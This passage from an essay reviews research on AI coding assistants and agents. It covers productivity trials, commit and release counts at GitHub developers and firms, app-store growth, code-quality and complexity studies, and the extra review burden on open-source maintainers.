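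Sixteen people are too few to represent the profession, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they thought AI might help a great deal. Their result also conflicts less with the company trials than it first appears, because long-serving Microsoft developers gained little from Copilot, and METR had recruited people who knew their code even better.

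From August 2025 METR ran the experiment again with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to include no effect. The researchers consider the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI and declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore tended to miss the jobs on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. The researchers think AI probably sped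 developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but their figures are very weak evidence of how much.

### The first evidence on quality

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals every year. In its 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, those who used AI more reported slightly higher productivity and better code. However, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in delivery throughput (how often and how quickly teams release changes) and a 7.2 percent fall in delivery stability, which is higher when fewer releases fail or need urgent repair. DORA suggested that AI leads people to submit larger changes, which are slower and riskier to release. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to look for this result. But one survey cannot show that AI caused these declines, since teams that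 were already struggling may have been quicker to adopt it.

*AI Copilot Code Quality*, a report published by GitClear in early 2025, classified 211 million changed lines of code written between 2020 and 2024. The share of copied and pasted lines rose from about 8 percent in 2021 to about 12 percent in 2024. Moved lines, which usually mean that someone is reorganising existing code for reuse elsewhere in the program, fell from about a quarter of all changes to under a tenth. Copying is quick, but someone has to fix any fault in the copied code everywhere it appears. GitClear could not tell which lines AI had written and had no comparison group, so other changes in the industry may explain part of the trend. The company sells software that tracks developers' work through their code changes, so it also stands to gain customers if managers worry about the quality of their code.

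In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to work with. In late 2024 they recruited 151 volunteers, nearly all of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a small web application, some with an AI assistant and some without, and the median time was about 31 percent shorter for those with one. The researchers then gave each of the remaining volunteers one of the finished versions at random and asked them to extend it without AI. If the assistants had made the code harder to work with, the volunteers who extended the AI-assisted versions should have been slower.

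They were about as fast, and their own code was about as good. The researchers scored it with CodeHealth, a measure that deducts points for more than 25 signs that code is hard to maintain. The lead author works for CodeScene, the company that sells CodeHealth, but completion times led to the same conclusion. A trial of this size could miss a small difference. It also covered only one round of changes to one application, whereas the duplication that GitClear measured causes harm as copies accumulate over years. Borg and colleagues suggest that later research examine the risks of bloated code and of developers no longer understanding the code they submit.

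### What the counts leave out

Cui and colleagues chose to count pull requests because habits within a company tend to keep their size stable. But an assistant may change those habits. A developer who used to submit one pull request of 300 lines might submit three of 100 lines, tripling the count for the same software.

Lines of code were already a poor measure of productivity before AI, and they can be even more misleading with it. In the 2025 METR trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines when AI was allowed, on jobs they had expected to take equally long. Since they also took 19 percent longer, lines per hour rose by about 24 percent. A manager tracking that figure would have seen productivity rise even though the work took longer to finish. Some of the extra lines may have been useful tests or documentation, but a line count includes them and padding alike.

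When developers finish more tasks, the extra ones may be worth less. Suppose a programmer spends 35 hours of her week on ordinary work that AI does not speed up. In the other 5 hours she uses AI to make five charts, each of which would have taken her 8 hours by hand. The same week's work would have taken 75 hours without AI, so she seems almost twice as productive. But she would never have spent 8 hours on one of those charts. If each is worth only as much as an hour of her ordinary work, her week was worth no more than 40 hours of ordinary work.

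In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics, about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figures may be too high, since developers in the 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed. Seven people gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two of the questions about value. The researchers could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR (2026) also used records of work with Claude Code to estimate time savings for seven of its own staff, and got factors from about 1.5 to 13. The note's author regarded these as a soft upper bound and thought the real productivity gain was substantially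 lower.

Cui's figure of 26 percent more pull requests could mean that customers got more software, or that developers divided similar work into smaller pieces or took on less important jobs. The trials and Hoffmann's study did not track releases, sales or pay. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, later studied coding assistants and agents at 718 firms and found that the gains in coding only partly carried over to the firms' software output.

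## Coding agents since 2025: more code, and how much more finished software

In 2025 coding tools went from suggesting code to carrying out whole tasks. An agent can read a project, change several files, run the tests and try again if they fail. GitHub added an agent mode to Copilot in February 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Code at about the same time. Developers usually run these as supervised agents, watching the work and approving the changes. From May 2025 they could also hand a task to an autonomous agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, which works on a remote computer and returns a pull request.

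### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who started using Copilot's original autocomplete or one of the later agents. They combined public records of each developer's work with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot. They identified users of other tools by the traces those tools leave, such as Claude Code's settings file.

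They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared how the output of the two changed. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable because by 2025 many people used AI without leaving any public sign of it, so some supposed non-users would have been users. The table gives the increase in a developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

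| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

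Demirer and colleagues report cumulative gains in commits of 40, 140 and 180 percent across three generations of AI coding tools. The combined gains are about 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases. These totals are sums of separate estimates, and the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022, so no group of developers in the study went from no AI to all three kinds of tool. Autonomous agents add nothing to the release total because they cannot publish a release.

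The release figure also rests on a small and unusual group. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier average, so they had to drop anyone who had published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters. The 20 percent increase therefore applies to people who were already releasing software, and leaves out anyone who used an agent to finish a first program, which is where optimists would expect much of the gain. Releases rose by 29 percent among Claude Code adopters and hardly at all among those who took up Copilot's agent mode or Codex. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may have attracted people who could do more with any tool.

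Demirer and colleagues' 109 percent gain in commits with supervised agents is an average of individual developers' percentage gains. It is higher than the growth in total commits because the least active developers gained most. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 percent, but together they make only 11 percent more commits. In the study, the quarter of developers who had made the fewest commits gained 217 percent, and the quarter who had made the most gained 62 percent. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a rise in total commits of about 70 percent.

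To check whether adopters were just entering a busy period, the researchers ran the same comparison for two products without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid account, had a burst of activity that faded to roughly nothing. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs, settled at 23 percent more commits, some of which Docker itself may have caused. The gains from agents were much larger than either and did not fade over 30 weeks. Among the first Claude Code users, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. That rise is hard to explain by a burst of enthusiasm months earlier.

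The earlier company trials support the new autocomplete result less well than Demirer and colleagues suggest. The trials of Cui and colleagues found 26 percent more pull requests and only about 14 percent more commits, according to the economist Alex Imas's review of the evidence (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). Demirer and colleagues consider their result consistent with those trials, but they found the opposite order, with commits up 36 percent and pull requests up 11 percent. The trial estimates were imprecise, so chance could account for the difference. Still, the smaller gain in pull requests than in commits, which is central to the new paper's argument, did not appear in the trials.

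### Inside 718 companies

GitHub's public projects include much hobby and volunteer work. Chen and Stratton studied companies instead, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events, such as commits, meetings and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval take longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design to compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

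After firms adopted coding assistants, lines of code rose by 12 percent, commits by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. After they adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, and all three increases were statistically significant.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton used Jira, a program teams use to list and track tasks. A team closes a Jira "issue" once the code for it is running in the live product, and an "epic" once a whole feature or project is complete. The numbers of closed issues and epics both rose slightly after agents arrived, but by too little to distinguish from chance, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12 percent. So at most about half of the 23 percent gain in pull requests, and possibly none of it, reached the finished product.

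If teams were taking on bigger tasks, a flat count would hide real growth. To check this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change. This check depends on the accuracy of the model, which estimates a task's size from what a team wrote about it.

Employment did not clearly change either. Chen and Stratton counted total staff from LinkedIn profiles and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent after agents arrived. Their estimate for engineers was much less precise and ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent, so it is consistent with firms cutting one engineer in ten or hiring a few more.

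Supervised and autonomous agents together raised commits by 143 percent among GitHub adopters, against 20 percent in the firms. Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as adoption. Demirer and colleagues measured from when a person started using an agent, while Chen and Stratton measured from when a firm did, and many engineers in an adopting firm use the tool rarely or never. If a fifth of the engineers double their commits and the rest carry on as before, the firm's commits rise by 20 percent. The GitHub figure also averages percentage changes, which gives great weight to people who had been doing little, and it covers volunteers who chose a tool early because they liked it. The firms' figures are more useful to a manager who wants to know what a company licence will do, while the GitHub figures may be more useful to a programmer considering whether to learn an agent.

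The results are closer for finished work. GitHub developers who started using supervised agents published 20 percent more releases, and firms completed at most 12 percent more tasks.

### Where the extra code gets stuck

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After agents arrived, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision, apparently because they had more to read and correct.

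A company can also clear its review queue by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that ordered its developers to double the number of pull requests merged into the product, a target it reached after ten months. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and grew with experience to about 1.5 times the old level. Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated tools soon checked more of the changes than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, though faults can take longer to surface. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so AI may not account for all of the gain.

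Demirer and colleagues describe this kind of bottleneck with a formula. At each step, such as turning commits into a pull request, the developer combines the output of the previous step with human effort. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Above 1, enough of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

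Let s be that elasticity, w the weight of the incoming code in the step's output, and A the factor by which the code increases. If human effort stays the same, then

output is multiplied by (w × A^r + 1 − w)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1) / s.

With s = 0.25, r is −3. If code and human effort have equal weight (w = 0.5), twice as much code gives (0.5 / 8 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.21 times the output. Ten times as much code gives 1.26 times the output, and even unlimited code gives about the same, because the first term is already close to zero. This is an illustration from the paper's appendix, not the researchers' estimate for software.

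Demirer and colleagues chose the values of s and w that best reproduce the autocomplete results, since autocomplete helps only with writing lines. These were an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75. They then applied the formula five times, once for each step from lines to releases.

| Step | Formula with fitted values | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% (starting point) | +228% |
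| Files | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

The fit is good, though a curve with two adjustable numbers has a fair chance of passing near five points that slope steadily downward. Under the fitted formula, even an infinite number of lines would raise releases by only about 9 percent, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster typing. Supervised agents exceeded that limit, with 20 percent more releases. The researchers conclude that agents also help with later steps, for instance by assembling changes and summarising them for reviewers, and they expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards the end of the process as tools improve.

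The formula's most doubtful assumption is that human effort at each step stays fixed. In the opening section's example, a change took 8 hours to write and 2 to check. If writing took no time and the programmer spent the whole week checking, the same person could finish five times as many changes. With effort fixed at each step, the gain is small. The formula therefore describes a firm fairly well in its first months with agents, when it still has the same reviewers and approval meetings, but poorly after it reorganises. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggested to Eastwood that firms use smaller teams and have more people merging, releasing and maintaining products. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton examine the separate question of how engineers now divide their time.

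Some of the loss may also be healthy. If an agent makes it easy to try four versions of a feature, a sensible team tries all four and releases the best. Commits then quadruple while releases stay the same, but users may get a better feature.

### Apps that nobody opens

Releases measure what developers do, so to see whether users gained anything, Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces up to May 2026. They also measured how much use each month's new programs got in their first three months. For this they used ratings on Apple's App Store and downloads on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, which offers add-ons for the Chrome browser.

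| Marketplace | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, spring 2026 | Early use of new apps, 2024 to 2025 | Share with a tiny audience, during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | roughly stable | 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | roughly stable | small rise (up to 100 downloads) |
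| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | falling, as before | 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) |

Google Play's figure had been above 120,000 in mid-2020, so the recent rise only halts a long decline. The fourth marketplace was SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. It showed no acceleration, and the researchers had no usage figures for it.

Thousands more apps were released each month, but people used new apps no more than before. One explanation is that many of the new apps are poor. An agent can write an app in a weekend, but someone still has to test it, polish it and find out what people want. If agents also attract makers who never planned to do that work, most of the extra apps will be poor. Another explanation is that good apps have trouble getting noticed. People have limited time, and the App Store's search page shows no more results than it used to. If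 twice as many apps compete for the same attention, each gets less, even if they are all as good as before. Demirer and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers are more confident that users did not benefit from a wider choice. They argue that if new apps had helped people switch to something that suited them better, without raising total use, more of those apps would have reached at least a small audience. That conclusion is too strong, because it relies on the share of new apps that find an audience rather than the number. Suppose the number of new iPhone apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 percent. For every 100 new apps before, there are now 200, and 28 of them reach ten ratings instead of 21, an increase of a third. Flat total use is then what we would expect if people had spread the same use over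 more apps. An app written for one family or one sports club would also fail this test, however useful it was to them.

Evidence on quality at this end of the market is mostly impressionistic. In MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*, an editor at a site that reviews Apple software reported that app makers had sent in many more pitches since late 2025, and that the mix of good and bad had not worsened noticeably. People who pitch to a reviewer have probably put more effort into their app than most, so this is evidence about the better apps. The data on books is better. Imas summarises a study in which Reimers and Waldfogel found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and average quality fell, mainly because of new authors. Yet the top 1,000 monthly releases in each category were better than before, and the researchers estimated that the larger choice could eventually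 raise the value readers get by a quarter to a half. Most readers never see the bad books, so a fall in average quality does them little harm. The same could happen with apps, but nobody has shown yet that the best new ones have improved.

### The latest counts

Figures for 2026 show the same gap growing. The firm Sensor Tower estimates that about 600,000 new apps were added to the App Store in 2025, up 30 percent, and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, double the number a year earlier (The Star, *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?*, 2026). Downloads rose by just 2 percent over the same six months (Mendes, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, 2026).

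The rise looks less extraordinary over a longer period. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* reports, also from Sensor Tower's data, that the number of new apps fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024. That implies about 890,000 new apps in 2016, long before coding assistants, and it took the doubling of 2026 to pass that peak. Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from what it collects, as MacStories' *App Store Chaos* points out. But Appfigures, a rival firm, found a similar trend, with iPhone launches up 80 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 89 percent in April (Digital Today).

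Spending grew faster than downloads, rising about 5 percent across both big app stores between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports that spending on apps other than games rose 14.6 percent to $24.4 billion, while spending on games fell 4.5 percent to $19.2 billion. Generative AI apps were the main source of the growth. People were paying for the AI services themselves, so the growth is little evidence of whether cheaper programming has created demand for other kinds of app.

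Software that programmers share with one another shows a later and narrower rise. Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), in *So where are all the AI apps?*, examined PyPI, the main public library of ready-made components in the programming language Python. They found no general surge in new components by early 2026. Then in March 2026 the monthly count passed 25,000, nearly double the figure a year before. Among the 15,000 most downloaded components, popular ones for building AI products received 21 to 26 releases in their first year, compared with about 10 for other popular ones. Their makers may be better at using AI, or investors may be paying for more people to work on them. Gallagher and Dimmendaal could not tell which matters more, but money would explain why the gain is much larger in the most popular AI components than in the rest.

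### Customers who build their own

Some new software never appears in a store. A company that used to buy a scheduling tool can now ask an agent to write one that runs on the company's own computers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) collects the available evidence. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in organisations worldwide in May and June 2026, 32 percent said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the product with coding agents.

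The survey did not cover what the skipped purchases were worth or whether the home-made tools worked. A skipped purchase could be a $10 subscription or a contract for millions. American investment figures suggest the amounts are still small, since purchased software has become a larger share of all software investment and installations of commercial programs have grown. Malo and colleagues also found 575 open-source projects that might replace particular commercial products, though nobody has confirmed that all of them do the same job. In one case, developers published early versions of 12 applications within 12 days, but it is unknown how complete or reliable these are.

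Malo and colleagues list several costs for a customer who builds software instead of buying it: writing the code, checking the program, moving data over, hosting, maintenance and any losses if the program fails. In an invented example, a tool costs $500 a month to buy, or $18,000 over three years. Before agents, the customer might have paid $30,000 for the code, $5,000 for checking and moving data and $300 a month for hosting and upkeep, which comes to $45,800 over the same period. If an agent cuts the cost of the code by 90 percent, to $3,000, the total falls to $18,800, and buying is still $800 cheaper. These other costs help explain why Malo and colleagues expect small, self-contained tools, such as one that records a screen or merges documents, to move in-house first. Such tools need little upkeep and do little damage when they fail, unlike a hospital's records system.

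Cheaper coding may benefit even customers who never build their own software. A supplier that knows a customer could build a replacement has a reason to keep its price down. Because this gain requires no new code, counts of commits, apps or releases would not include it.

### Is this a Jevons effect?

The software equivalent of Jevons's calculation for coal is

programming hours = new programs × hours per program.

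Programming work shows a Jevons effect only if the number of programs grows by a larger factor than the hours per program shrink. The number of new iPhone apps doubled in the first half of 2026, so total hours rose only if the hours per app fell by less than half. If agents cut the work on an app from 200 hours to 40, making twice as many apps would take 60 percent fewer hours in total. Nobody has measured how many hours a new app now takes. Many of the makers are also new to programming, so their hours would add to the total without giving professional programmers more work.

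In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, where most of the people are professionals, engineering employment did not change detectably. If agents cut the hours per finished task, these firms either kept the saved time as slack or spent it on something other than more tasks, such as rework and review. This is no sign of a Jevons effect in labour, but the estimate's wide margin of error does not rule out a modest one.

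The Jevons effect is clearest for code. A line of code has become much cheaper, and developers produce so many more lines that total spending on writing and running code may well have risen too. Jevons's furnace owners, however, burned more coal because customers bought far more iron. With apps, the output of code has grown several times over, while consumption of the finished product has grown by 2 percent. Optimists can reasonably reply that people also took decades to find uses for the steam engine, and that these counts leave out tools built inside companies.

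The two main studies are also dated, because they follow developers only to March 2026, before the strongest current models. Malo and colleagues report that the length of task leading agents complete with 50 percent success has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. If that pace continued, agents in early December could handle tasks nearly four times as long as when the data ended. Demirer and colleagues' figure of 20 percent more releases from supervised agents may therefore be too low for today's tools, particularly if newer agents are better at review. The 2 percent growth in downloads, which runs to the end of June, depends less on the tools than on how much time people have for apps.

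## Quality since 2025

Counts of apps and lines of code don't measure software quality. Researchers measure several different things as quality. A program can pass every test and still be hard to change, or be well written and still be useless.

| Part of quality | What researchers usually count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Reverts, which are accepted changes that developers later undo | Faults that someone quietly rewrites or nobody notices |
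| Security flaws | Risky patterns in new code, such as a password written into it | Flaws that depend on how parts of a program interact |
| Complexity | A score for how hard the code is to follow | Whether a person will ever need to read it |
| Rework | Revisions to a change before a project accepts it | Changes that needed revision and did not get it |
| Failures in service | Outages, lost data and leaks | Incidents that companies keep private |
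| Usefulness | Sales, downloads and ratings | Tools people make only for themselves |

Most of the evidence since 2025 comes from open-source projects, because anyone can download their code and run these counts.

### Projects that adopted Cursor or an agent

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied projects that adopted Cursor, the code editor most programmers used in METR's first trial. Cursor lets a project store instructions for its AI in a settings file, so the researchers dated adoption by the month in which that file appeared. They found 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 and that at least ten GitHub users had bookmarked. They compared these with 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had been similarly active over the previous six months. They tracked both groups until August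 2025 and analyzed the data using difference-in-differences.

To assess the code, they ran SonarQube, a program that inspects code without executing it. It flags likely faults, security problems and awkward constructions, with some false alarms. It also scores cognitive complexity, which rises when branches and loops are nested inside one another.

In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55 percent more commits. The gain had disappeared by the third month, but warnings stayed about 30 percent higher on average, and complexity about 42 percent higher.

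He and colleagues argue that the extra complexity slowed later work. But their estimates suggest that this can explain only part of the lost speed, since complexity would have had to rise by about 300 percent to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor on jobs it did well, became frustrated with harder ones and gave up. Projects did keep a speed gain in months when developers were still editing the settings file. Developers who gave up would have lost the help with new code but kept the code they had already added.

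A settings file shows only that someone tried Cursor. Many developers in the comparison group probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever people already used. Volunteer projects also often don't require the tests and reviews that companies do.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for agents that submit their own pull requests. Most of the projects adopted these agents in mid-2025. Warnings rose by about 18 percent and complexity by about 39 percent. Only projects that had shown no sign of using an AI editor before became lastingly faster. In the 117 projects that had used one, complexity was already rising faster than in the comparison group two months before they adopted agents, so agents cannot have caused all of the increase.

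Some projects give agents written rules, such as which commands to run before finishing or how to name things. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the same projects by whether they had saved any such rules or settings by November 2025. The table shows the average change after adoption, and asterisks mark changes too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

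| Projects | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor (He and colleagues) | +3%* | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agents after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | +3%* | −6%* | +19%* | +43% |
| Agents as first AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| The same, without written rules (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues) | +38% | +48% | +24% | +53% |
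| The same, with written rules (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues) | +28% | +69% | +14% | +27% |

Complexity rose half as much in projects with rules as in those without. This is promising because rules take only an afternoon to write, but it is weak evidence that they worked. Fewer than 4 percent of the projects with rules in this comparison had them before first using an agent, so most wrote them alongside the agent's work or afterwards. Teams that write rules may also review more carefully or pay for better models. The gap in complexity is about 1.3 standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

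Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that, in 441 private company projects, developers never changed about three-quarters of the rule files after first saving them. At the NUMMI car plant, by contrast, supervisors traced each fault to a cause the team could fix.

The spread of AI tools could lower quality in at least three ways. The tools may write worse code than people do, people may check the code less carefully, or the extra output may consist of projects that weren't worth doing before. The three studies in the table followed the same projects before and after adoption, so an influx of poor new projects cannot explain their results.

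### Do the tools write worse code?

If a team doubles a program by adding more code of the same kind, its complexity score and number of warnings roughly double too. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that accounts for growth in each project's code. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9 percent. So most of the decline came from writing more code, and only a small part from code that was harder to follow. Even that 9 percent may overstate the harm, because the score reflects how people read code, and an agent may handle nested loops better than a person does.

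The size of a program still matters to the people who maintain it. If the number of faults per change stays the same and a team accepts twice as many changes, it has twice as many faults to find.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined individual changes instead of whole projects. It covered 37,623 pull requests submitted between December 2024 and July 2025 and checked whether developers undid the accepted ones within 90 days.

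| Who wrote the change | Pull requests | Share accepted | Accepted changes later undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people, and in opposite directions. Agents did slightly better on security. Risky patterns appeared in 2.9 percent of their changes, compared with 4.6 percent of people's, mainly because agents less often wrote passwords and access keys into the code. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5 percent, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, so there was more room for something risky.

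These figures are reassuring about the changes that projects accept, but less so about everything agents write. Copilot's ordinary revert rate is partly due to reviewers, who had already rejected more than half of its pull requests. Codex's low rate may also partly reflect the projects it worked on. The human changes came from 810 projects, and most of the agent changes came from other projects, which may revert fewer changes regardless of who writes them. People may also give agents simpler and better-defined tasks, and Kraishan could not separate the effect of easier tasks from that of code quality.

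The results for single changes and for whole projects are compatible, because a hundred acceptable changes can add up to a program that is larger and more tangled than it needs to be. Borg's trial covered only one round of changes, so it could not detect this build-up.

### Do people check less?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* described a company whose reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Open-source projects show a milder version of the same shift.

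*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and from people in the same projects. Among those with a recorded review, at least one person took part in reviewing 42 percent of the agents' pull requests and 47 percent of the human ones. People reviewed agents' work without AI much less often, at 8 percent against 25 percent for human work, but mixed reviews by people and AI were more common for agents' work. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on human ones.

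Some maintainers also let an AI review pull requests in their name. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make programs run faster, found AI-written reviews under the maintainer's account on 220 of one project's 283 agent pull requests. On 162 of those 220, the AI review was the only comment from anyone but the submitter. Across all the projects in the study, someone other than the submitter approved 35 percent of agents' pull requests and 53 percent of people's. About 95 percent of the approved pull requests in each group were merged.

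When people do review AI-written code, they seem to spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of comments and revisions for AI-generated code. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, found no sign that reviewers were neglecting code in two busy projects that make software for running AI models. In one of them, vLLM, developers merged 38 pull requests a month in 2023 and about 800 a month in 2025 and the first half of 2026, while comments per pull request rose from 0.9 to 3.6. Automated accounts made up an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the increase in comments, though that estimate comes from a very small sample. Both projects also attracted many more contributors over those years, so smaller projects may not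 have kept up as well.

Overall acceptance rates are a poor guide to how strict reviewers are, because agents do much of their work in projects that accept nearly everything. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes to the files that specify how cloud services set up servers. Projects accepted 79 percent of people's pull requests, 76 percent of those disclosed as agents' work and 87 percent of those written by agents without disclosure. Within the same project, however, acceptance rates were lower for agents than for people, by 4 percentage points for undisclosed work and 10 points for disclosed work. The agents' work may have been poorer, or reviewers may have been harsher when they knew an agent had written it.

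*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research on why agents' pull requests fail. Most rejections happen because reviewers abandon the pull request, someone else has already done the same work, or the code fails to build or pass its tests. Many projects close these pull requests without commenting on the code. Ignored pull requests get hardly any review, but they don't add faults to the product.

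### Who does the extra work

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines who does the work that additional contributions create. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and recommended it for certain programming languages. The paper compares Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in others. Commits rose by 43.5 percent among the contributors who had been least active. Pull requests needed 2.4 percent more revision before they met the projects' standards. Core developers, the experienced people who decide which contributions to accept, reviewed 6.5 percent more code and made 19 percent fewer commits of their own.

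The additional reviewing probably does not account for the whole fall in core developers' coding. If each review took as long as before, a 6.5 percent increase in reviewing would use up 19 percent of their coding time only if they had already spent about three times as many hours reviewing as coding. More likely, reviews became much slower or something else reduced their output.

The result can be reconciled with Hoffmann's finding that Copilot moved maintainers towards coding and away from managing. Hoffmann and colleagues compared maintainers who received free access with similar ones who did not, and both groups faced the same stream of contributions from other people. An assistant can help the maintainer who has it while other people's assistants add to the contributions waiting for review. Both studies concern early versions of Copilot, so they provide little evidence about how large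 either effect is with agents.

Outsiders can also use AI to produce things other than code, such as reports of security flaws. In January 2026 the makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for such reports because reviewers were spending too much time on AI-generated ones that described no real flaw.

Few projects have banned AI outright. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects, found written rules about AI contributions in 245 of them, and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel. Of the 281 policies, 83 percent allowed or encouraged AI-written code and 15 percent, about 42, forbade it. Two-thirds called for close human involvement, such as testing and understanding the code, and nearly half required contributors to disclose their use of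 AI. The most common defences against poor submissions were closing pull requests quickly and blocking the people who sent them.

Project bans on AI-written code are a weak guide to its quality. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes the ban from Aseprite, a drawing program: "We're not going to merge code generated by AI". Some projects refuse AI code to limit the work of maintaining it. But *You can contribute if you* (2026) counts 16 that cite uncertainty over who owns the copyright and 8 that raise ethical objections, which better tools would not resolve.

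### Will maintainers keep going?

Maintainers rarely charge for their software, but many benefit from the attention it gets. People who read the documentation may buy a paid version, hire the maintainer or offer to help. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when an AI agent chooses and installs the software and the user never visits the project.

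In their model, a developer pays to write a program before knowing how good it will be, then decides whether sharing it will bring enough attention to cover the cost of documenting and maintaining it. For users, the value of everything on offer is

average quality × ease of use × (number of programs)^(1/σ),

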